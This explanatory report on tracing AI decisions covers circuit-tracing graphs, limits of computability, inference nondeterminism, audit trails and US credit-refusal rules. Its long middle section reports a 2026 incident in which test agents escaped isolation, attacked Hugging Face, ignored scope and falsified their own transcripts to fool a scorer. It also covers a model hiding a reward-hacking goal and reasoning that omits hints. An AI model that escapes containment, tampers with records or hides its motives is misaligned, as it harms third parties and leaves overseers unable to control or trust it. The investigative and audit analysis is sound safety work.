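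### Pruning a graph and testing it

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, a program ignores the signs of the edges and converts the inputs of each node into shares that add up to one. If a feature supplies 40% of the input to the answer, and a word in the prompt supplies 50% of the input to that feature, the word has a 20% influence on the answer along that path. The program adds up each node's influence over all paths, then keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80% of the total.

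Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, but the graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Heavier pruning makes a graph easier to read but less complete. Ameisen and colleagues compared several pruning settings on one prompt for an acronym, using a completeness score. The score measures the share of the input to important nodes that the remaining features explain. A graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 scored 0.70, and one with 27 scored 0.58.

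Researchers then label the surviving features by reading texts that activate them, and group by hand those that seem to play the same role. The simple diagrams in the two papers come from this last step, which relies on the researchers' judgement.

The finished graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in that model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. The direct effect of one feature on the next is nearly certain to match the prediction, because with the attention patterns held fixed, it follows from how the researchers built the graph. The indirect effects are the informative part of the test. Suppressing one feature should weaken a second, which should weaken a third and change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, which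 are easy to interpret and do not depend on the transcoder's labels.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The prompt in the first example is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Haiku completes it with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model memorised a similar sentence or got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital.

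In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which makes the names of capitals more likely. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both activate a "say Austin" group, which raises the probability of the answer. The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two steps.

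The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that were not capitals.

In the most convincing test, the researchers swapped one state for another. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some required stronger activation, perhaps because such places fit less naturally into this part of the model.

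This is causal traceability for one answer, because the account includes an intermediate step, and changing that step changes the output as predicted. But the account is much simpler than the model. For instance, one of the "Texas" features responds to text about the state's law and government, which has little to do with the question.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku correctly gives the sum of 36 and 59 as 95. A child at school would add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens. The graph shows two paths that run side by side:

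- An approximate path treats the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, and arrives at a sum of roughly 92.
- A last-digit path works like a memorised table. Features for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activate features for a sum ending in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98. The tens digit did not change, and the 8 is the last digit one would get by adding 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers. The experiments support the claim that the two paths are separate, but they do not show that anyone can predict exactly what happens when one fails.

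Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. Their explanation is that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic separately, through whatever changes to the weights reduce its errors. A bank that asks its model why it refused someone a loan could receive the reasons that loan officers usually give, whether or not those reasons affected the decision.

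The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active where nobody had expected arithmetic, such as just before the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's publication year is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can run all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when a feature is active. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they labelled features from sample texts alone. For example, they took the feature for adding 6 and 9 to be one for sums ending in 5. Nobody can list every possible loan application, so a label such as "unstable employment" would be harder to check.

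### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas and addition examples. They estimate that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One cause is that the attention patterns are fixed. The graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it. When the researchers asked a three-option question about the year the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text following the letter B. It did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, because the important computation happened in attention. The graph of a decision on a long loan file could have the same gap if the decision depended on which of many documents the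 model drew on.

The error nodes can hide just as much. In one test, the prompt used scrambled letters and capitals to disguise a request for a program to steal passwords, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words. They expected this, because a transcoder copies the model less well on text unlike its training data. This is a serious weakness for an investigator, since accidents often come from unusual inputs.

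Graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a model can give an answer because a feature is inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are normally active, and familiar names switch them off. If the model invents a fact about someone whose name it recognises, it does so partly because these features were inactive. A researcher who already suspects this can add them to the graph, but finding the relevant ones among tens of millions of inactive features is an unsolved problem.

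Features can also be narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. An auditor studying how a model uses "debt" might have to find and group many features, each covering only some contexts, and could easily miss a few.

The researchers also measured how closely the graphs follow the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. They then made the same small changes inside the original model and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more trustworthy about neighbouring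 steps than about the long chain of steps that connects an application to a decision.

Finally, the work is slow. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained researcher can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, but needs more time to validate it. Anthropic estimated that each circuit takes a few hours, for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains one token, so at an hour and a half per token, the bank's 500-token letter of refusal would take 750 hours, or about 19 working weeks.

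An auditor could skip most of the letter and trace only the word "refuse" if the model makes the decision at that word. Models that write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer spread the decision over many tokens. Anthropic accepts that both the method and the way people interpret its results would have to improve before anyone could trace such decisions.

### Open tools and models that are easier to trace

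Outside researchers can now use the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a software library for models with publicly available weights, and the website Neuronpedia hosts an interface for exploring the graphs. A bank that rents a closed model could not make these graphs, because the method requires access to the model's weights and internal activity.

Another approach is to train models that need no replacement. Researchers at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They forced most of the weights to be zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections. They then isolated the circuits responsible for simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These circuits were small enough to follow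 from neuron to neuron.

These are the model's own neurons, so the method avoids the errors a transcoder makes when copying them. However, sparser weights made the models less capable. Larger models improved the trade-off, but keeping the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult. The 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the bank's letter would be roughly a thousand times larger than that. For now, the approach shows that engineers can make small models traceable if they accept worse performance, and a regulator could reasonably ask whether a narrow task needs a large model.

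### What an algorithm can do in principle

The obstacles so far are practical, and better methods might reduce them. In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act* (2024), Boche, Fojtik and colleagues argue that some legal requirements, such as transparency and a right to explanation, may be impossible to meet on digital computers in certain settings, even with unlimited time and memory. They connect trustworthiness to verifiable correctness, meaning that an algorithm should produce results that are provably right, or at least right to within any margin the user chooses.

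Boche and colleagues first prove that sorting real-valued inputs into classes is not computable if two of the classes come arbitrarily close to each other. A function of real numbers is computable if some program can take better and better approximations of the input and produce the output to any desired precision.

The bank's original rule, to refuse anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income, shows why. Suppose the program receives the debt ratio one decimal digit at a time, and the ratio begins 0.4000. Even after a million zeros, the program cannot determine whether a later digit will take the ratio above 0.4. It may have to wait forever to be certain, and any answer it gives before then may be wrong.

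So the theorem applies to a one-line written rule as much as to a neural network, even though the written rule is the most traceable system discussed so far. The theorem rules out a guarantee of correctness at the boundary, but not a trace.

Their second result is about training. For any learning algorithm, any number of examples and any margin of error, however large, there is always a network of a given design, with at least three units in the first hidden layer, that the algorithm cannot recover. Whatever examples that network generates, the learned weights will differ from the weights of every equivalent network by more than the margin. So no training method is guaranteed to reconstruct every network from data. But a bank only needs a model that performs well enough on its applicants, and an account of what that model did.

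Both impossibility results depend on real numbers with unlimited precision, which computers do not use. Bank debts come in whole cents, digital pictures have a limited number of brightness levels, and the weights in the 70-billion-parameter example could take two bytes each. Boche and colleagues show that the results no longer hold once the numbers are rounded to a fixed precision and a classifier's inputs stay within bounds. The number of possible inputs is then finite, so a table listing the right answer for each would count as an algorithm.

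Still, no algorithm can check in general whether the rounded problem faithfully represents a continuous problem that is not computable. This matters for an aircraft camera, because light and distance vary continuously and somebody has to decide whether the pixels capture enough of them. It matters much less for a loan, because the contract and the lending policy already use rounded amounts.

The positive result has little practical value either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 different prompts of 50 tokens, so nobody could build the table. For real models, the computation a check takes and the accuracy of the available methods matter far more than computability.

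Boche and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of trustworthiness is strict and that others are easier to put into practice. Their argument is a good reason not to legally require guaranteed correctness on every possible input. It is a much weaker reason to think that logs or explanations are impossible, because a log can accurately record a wrong decision, and a bank can give the true reason for a refusal it should not have made.

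### Could tracing satisfy a legal mandate?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the optimistic case in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares the aim to an MRI scan for AI and sets Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. He cites mortgage lending as one example of a field where the law already keeps opaque models out, because lenders must be able to explain their decisions.

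The circuit-tracing work gives this view some support, because larger transcoders copied their models more accurately and had features that were easier to interpret. AI systems may take over part of the slow labelling and checking. Many mandates also require something narrower than a complete account of a model. If a regulator wants to know whether an applicant's neighbourhood affected a refusal, the bank could replace the features for one neighbourhood with those for another, as in the Texas and California swap, and see whether the decision changes. The result would be stronger evidence than post hoc feature scores from a separate method, because the intervention takes place inside the model that made the decision.

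Lindsey and colleagues also found a concealed goal in a model. Other researchers had trained it to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this. One feature representing these flaws was active in all 100 short test dialogues. The model also had odd habits, such as adding a verse about the poem it had just written. Suppressing the features related to the flaws cut the probability of this verse from about 48% to 12%. The test was easier than a real audit because the researchers knew in advance that there was a goal to find, but an auditor who only asked the model about its aims would probably have learned nothing.

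The opposing argument is that certification has to cover everything a system might do, and a graph covers only one token of one answer. The Dallas experiment proves that a two-step mechanism exists in Haiku, but not that the model uses two steps for other cities. No number of such graphs would show that an unwanted mechanism is absent, which is the assurance aircraft engineers need when they look for code that doesn't trace to any requirement.

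Lindsey and colleagues largely agree with this criticism as it applies to their present method. They write that if the method found no problems in a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model is safe, because there would be a significant chance they had missed something.

A clean inspection is only modest evidence of safety if inspections miss most flaws. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and that an inspection finds such a flaw a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean inspection, the chance is still 0.075 / 0.975, or 7.7%. If the inspection found 95% of flaws, a clean result would lower the chance to about 0.6%. The progress Amodei hopes for would therefore make inspections much stronger evidence, though still not proof.

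Larger transcoders may not be enough. In the tests on the 18-layer model, the largest ones copied the original's outputs better but showed signs of following its mechanisms slightly less faithfully. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training directly for faithfulness, and consider finding a way to explain attention one of the most important next steps.

Explaining individual decisions is more promising than certifying a whole model. A bank could accept a graph as an explanation only if the error nodes had little influence and the interventions worked, and send all other cases, perhaps three out of four with present methods, to a loan officer. The bank would also need a separate check on attention, because a graph with few error nodes can still leave out why the model picked one piece of information over another.

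This would work only for a locked model, because researchers fit a transcoder to one particular checkpoint. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a chip widely used in AI data centres. A bank that retrained such a model every night and wanted a new transcoder each time would need about 160 of these chips running around the clock. After a small update, the bank could keep using the old transcoder, but someone would have to measure its errors and repeat the interventions to check whether the old explanations still held.

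## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and what records could show

Tracing a single token through a model takes hours, so investigators of a real incident begin with records of what the system did. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but hundreds of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident was a severe test of record traceability because the agents left a vast record and tampered with some of it.

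The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine, supplied the data, and could remove confidential details from their report. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day as METR's, 26 August.

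### What the investigators had

METR worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board that the agents had set up without permission. The board had 1.2 million entries but only about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, because the agents had cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts.

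METR established from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged 5 million tokens, or nearly 4 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours per transcript and more than 160 working years for all of them. METR therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading.

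These analysts made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR found no case of an analyst lying but is not confident that it would have noticed. The figure of 700 attackers comes from this kind of automated reading, so it is an estimate.

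### Tracing a message back to its author

METR tested the records by picking messages from the board at random and looking for the action that had written each one. At first it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face, METR could trace three to an author. In a larger check, OpenAI estimated that those transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

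OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts that it had selected with a much simpler search for any mention of the board. Some were already in the earlier set. The analysts traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them and identified the probable author of six more. METR concludes that the agents in its final set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. With one miss in 100 messages, the true share could still be about 95%, so "well over" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports.

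The larger set also changed the findings. METR learned only on its third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. If METR had stopped after the second visit, it would have treated those transcripts as accurate.

### Gaps and false entries

The final set still had gaps. The agents' software environments sometimes reset to an earlier state, which wiped the most recent part of the transcript. One agent wrote in its chain of thought that it had found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Other transcripts end before the agent stopped working. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

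The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. METR estimated these from moments when an agent had happened to look up the time, assuming that the steps in between took equally long. If an agent saw a clock at 14:00 and again 60 steps later at 15:00, the 20th step after the first reading would be assigned the time 14:20. That estimate would be wrong if one early step had taken half an hour. METR checked the method against known times and found it accurate in most cases, but it would not have been needed if a log had recorded the time of each action.

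False entries are a more serious problem, and METR found clear evidence of them in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it had exploited a particular weakness in a program. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything, but they expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts for how they had got them, although OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts. They therefore looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. In one trial, the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST" for a command that should have printed "REAL".

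All the false entries that METR found were small, obvious tests. It found no case of an agent erasing earlier entries, but it accepts that sufficiently skilful tampering could be invisible. Agents could also have altered the messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had already gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks this is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

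The records also don't explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including all of the attack's main coordinators that METR had identified. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs. The transcripts recorded what each agent did, but the explanation probably lay in the systems that started and stopped the agents.

### Nine days to identify the source

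The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, but while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that agents had stored in an outside account. They called Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords and keys after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, the two companies could connect their cases.

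Neither company's records were enough to identify the source of the attack. Identifying it required a phone call or message between people who each held half of the evidence. Earlier records could have led OpenAI to act sooner. On 27 June, its staff traced another alert to a run of the same test, in which agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this and similar episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that in early July the significance of the agents' communication was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response.

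### How firmly the records establish a motive

METR writes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. This fits the rest of the evidence. Agents that could already calculate a flag had little use for a stolen one, and many had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

The numbers behind the finding are weaker. METR's analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They detected an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. They chose the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. If about 15 of the agents in the first group belonged in the second, the two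 groups would be the same size.

OpenAI's report puts more weight on solutions. According to the report, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. The two accounts are compatible, since an agent could want both, but readers can't tell from the published evidence which motive was the main one. OpenAI allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word.

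METR's investigation did not cover why the agents were disposed to act this way. OpenAI notes that it had trained the research model during a period when agents were already using an unintended message board and had unintended internet access. That suggests the model learned the habit in training, but proving it would require data provenance. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

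### Could investigators replay a run?

Running an agent again from the same starting point would let investigators check a doubtful transcript against a new one. They could not do this with the main model in this case because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either. This was a reasonable safety measure, but it left the written record as the only evidence of what the model would do.

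Access to the model would not have been enough, because the software picks each token by a random draw. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw matters. The software divides every score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. In the bank's example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of "refuse" from 55% to 88%. At a temperature of zero, the software skips the draw and always picks the token with the highest score.

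One would expect the same input to give the same output every time at that setting. In practice it often doesn't, because computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and −1,000:

- (1,000 + 4) − 1,000 = 1,000 − 1,000 = 0, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000.
- (1,000 − 1,000) + 4 = 0 + 4 = 4.

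If this sum were the score for "refuse" and the score for "approve" were 2, the order of addition would decide whether the application was approved. Real computers usually keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller and only matter when two tokens have almost the same score. But a long answer has many points where this can happen.

Mahale attributed the changing order to servers processing many users' requests together. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, shows how this happens. A graphics chip has many cores that work in parallel. When the server is busy, each core can add up one whole list of numbers. When there are few requests, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each list among several cores and combines their partial sums. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

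Many engineers had blamed a race between cores, in which the core that finishes first adds its number first. Thinking Machines tested this by repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, and got exactly the same result each time. So a server that received the same set of requests again would give the same answers, but a user who repeats their own request can't control which other requests the server receives.

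To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Each new token depends on the text before it, so one small difference can change the rest of the answer.

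Thinking Machines fixed this by rewriting the operations so that they always add in the same order, however many requests arrive together. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first version of the fix took 55 seconds, and a better one took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise it, so it could get faster. A bank that handles a few thousand applications a day could probably accept the current delay.

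The fix does not guarantee the same result on different hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, found that changing the number or version of the chips could change a model's answers considerably. The problem was worst in models that reason at length, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the chain of thought.

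Long runs are therefore very hard to reproduce. If rounding changed only one token in a million, a transcript of 5 million tokens would have less than a 1% chance of coming out the same. The agents in this case also read one another's messages and used live websites, so an exact replay would have needed the same messages to arrive at the same moments and the same pages to be online.

In a more limited kind of replay, investigators can give the model the recorded text up to the point where an agent joined the attack, then sample the next step 100 times without carrying it out. If the model joins in 90 of the samples, the original decision reflected a strong tendency rather than chance. Investigators can also calculate how probable each recorded token was, which would help to show whether a given checkpoint wrote the transcript. Both tests require the model's weights, so a developer that restricts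 access to a dangerous model needs to keep a secure way for investigators to use it.

### Does written reasoning explain an action?

METR could see from the chains of thought some of the reasoning behind the agents' actions. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, and it decided to continue. METR's searches found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none of them did. A list of actions alone would not have distinguished these agents from those that never considered it.

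This evidence is reliable only to the extent that what a model writes reflects what determines its behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues had already found that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1 in an addition it had done another way. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic studied the problem in models that reason before they answer. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

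In another experiment, they trained a model on tasks that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to do this on more than 99% of the prompts, but in five of six settings its reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. These models date from early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the models in the Hugging Face case. The method is still useful because it compares a model's stated reasoning with a known cause of its answer.

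The July transcripts allow only part of that comparison. When an agent wrote that it would post a file to the board and then posted it, the action confirmed the plan. A model also has less room to keep its reasoning out of the text during a long attack than when answering a multiple-choice question, because it has to write down intermediate results to use them later. But actions don't confirm statements about motive in the same way, since an agent that wanted answers and one that wanted to study the scorer could both have downloaded the same dataset. METR's finding about motive therefore rests on those statements, which are the hardest part of the record to check.

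There is some reason to trust the agents' written reasoning in this case. METR searched for agents that planned to manipulate their own chains of thought to fool the scorer and found none, although many planned to falsify their actions. The agents apparently did not expect the scorer to read their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their chains of thought. A model that learned to expect its reasoning to be read might write it differently, so this kind of evidence could become less reliable as developers use it more. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes more monitoring of chains of thought.

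### What a sufficient audit trail would contain

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes a single chronological record that covers a model from its training data to its use. The record would include decisions as well as technical events, so that each approval or exception appears beside the change it allowed, with the reasons and the name of the person responsible. Instructions, document stores, tool definitions and safety rules would have version numbers, and the record would show who changed them and when. The proposal is partly a response to the logging duties in the EU AI Act.

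For agents like those in the July incident, a sufficient trail would need at least the following:

- **A separate identity for each run**, tied to the exact checkpoint, instructions, tools and permissions. Before the break-in, many of OpenAI's research runs had shared one set of credentials for the system that hosted the board, and a log that records only shared credentials can't distinguish one agent from another.
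- **Every action, with its time and result**, from two sources: the agent's transcript and the machine that carried out the command. A false result in the transcript would then conflict with the other record.
- **Everything agents write to shared systems**, even if those systems are not meant for communication. The agents' own names on the board were unreliable, and after one impersonated another by mistake, some began to add cryptographic signatures to their messages.
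- **The chain of thought**, stored with the actions it preceded.
- **What a partial replay needs**, which means the weights, the settings, any random draws, and the versions of the software and chips.
- **Starts, stops and resets**, which might have explained why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July.
- **Human decisions**, including those to do nothing. The advice on 27 June to let the test continue would have an author, a reason and a condition for reviewing it.

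The proposal also requires the record to be tamper-evident. A common method is to include in each entry a digest of the one before. If someone later alters entry 40, its digest no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, and hiding the change would require altering entry 41 and every entry after it. Keeping a copy of the latest digest somewhere else exposes even that. But the digests only protect an entry after the system has written it. If an agent falsifies a result before it reaches the log, the chain of digests will preserve the false result. The logging system therefore has to run where agents cannot reach it, which is difficult to guarantee when agents have gained administrator access to the machines around them.

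The trail also has to continue between companies. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* suggests using shared identifiers in different organisations' records. For example, if OpenAI's network had attached an identifier to every request leaving a test environment, Hugging Face could have asked OpenAI about a particular run on the first day. Agents that found another way out would send requests without the identifier, so OpenAI would also need to compare its outgoing traffic with the requests it had labelled and investigate any mismatches.

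## Credit decisions, where the applicant is owed the reasons

An audit trail would show which version of the bank's model refused the woman with debts of 45% of her income and what data it used, but not why it refused her. In credit, unlike most areas where companies use AI, the law entitles applicants to the reasons. The US Congress added this right to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, decades before lenders had neural networks, and it applies whatever model a lender uses.

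### What a refusal letter must contain

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. The lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, publishes an official commentary on the regulation. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must name a principal factor even if the applicant may not see how it relates to repayment, as with the age of a car.

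The letter can be short. The commentary doesn't require a specific number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough in place of "too short a period of residence". The woman's letter could consist of two phrases, "debt relative to income" and "length of employment". A developer looking for a fault would want much more detail. But the letter must name factors the model actually relied on, and the lender can't be sure it does without knowing how much each factor mattered.

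When a model and a loan officer both assess an application, the reasons for refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the model passes the application and the officer then refuses it, the letter must give the factors the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses the application, the letter must draw on both the factors in the score and those the officer reviewed.

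On a traditional scorecard, each factor earns its own points and the total decides. The commentary accepts several ways of picking the reasons and describes two. In both, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average, but one uses the average of applicants who only just passed and the other the average of all applicants. Suppose a lender requires 80 points:

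| | Points for debt | Points for credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 30 | 25 |
| Average of those who just passed | 46 | 35 |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 45 |

Compared with the average for applicants who barely passed, the applicant is 16 points short on debt and 10 short on history, so debt is the main reason. Compared with the average for all applicants, she is 10 points short on debt and 20 short on history, so history is the main reason. Both methods comply with the regulation. With only two factors, the letter would name both, but on a scorecard with twenty, the choice of average can determine which four the letter names.

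### Two circulars on complex models, both withdrawn

A neural network does not assign points to individual factors, so some lenders might claim that they cannot identify the reasons. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), known as circular 2022-03, rejected that defence. The bureau stated that the law does not permit a lender to use a complex algorithm if this means it cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own method does not excuse the lender. In an endnote, the bureau added that post hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the fact, only approximate a model. Lenders had to be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

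In Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023 and formally published the following April, the CFPB (2024) warned lenders against giving vague reasons by ticking the nearest item on the checklist in Regulation B's sample letters. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of future income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, since "purchasing history" would be too broad.

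The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 and lists them on its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day, by the National Consumer Law Center's count (NCLC, 2025). In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the bureau gave general reasons for the whole batch. It wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where it reduced the burden of compliance, and it was cutting back its own enforcement. The bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

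The Act, the regulation and the commentary are still in force, and the circulars mostly quoted them. Lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the bureau applied these rules to opaque models, but the rules still apply to those models. NCLC advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

The bureau also amended Regulation B in April 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, describes three changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. One of them removed the "effects test" from the regulation as of 21 July 2026. Under that test, a neutral-looking policy could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group more than others. Without it, an applicant who suspects discrimination may depend more on evidence of why the lender refused her, which could make accurate reasons more important.

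### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors examine the models themselves, to limit the damage from models that are wrong or that banks misuse. Three US agencies issued new guidance for this on 17 April 2026, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that it replaces the guidance supervisors had relied on since 2011. The new guidance covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern models, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the OCC, which regulates national banks. Validation includes checking whether a model's design is sound and how its results turn out.

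The guidance applies to complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules without such a theory behind them, so it would not cover the bank's original rule of refusing anyone with debts above 40% of income. It would normally cover a credit model that the bank trained on past loans. It would not cover a large language model that made the same decision, even though such models are the hardest to trace, because the agencies consider generative and agentic AI too new and fast-changing to include.

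It is also unenforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In the same bulletin, the OCC rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

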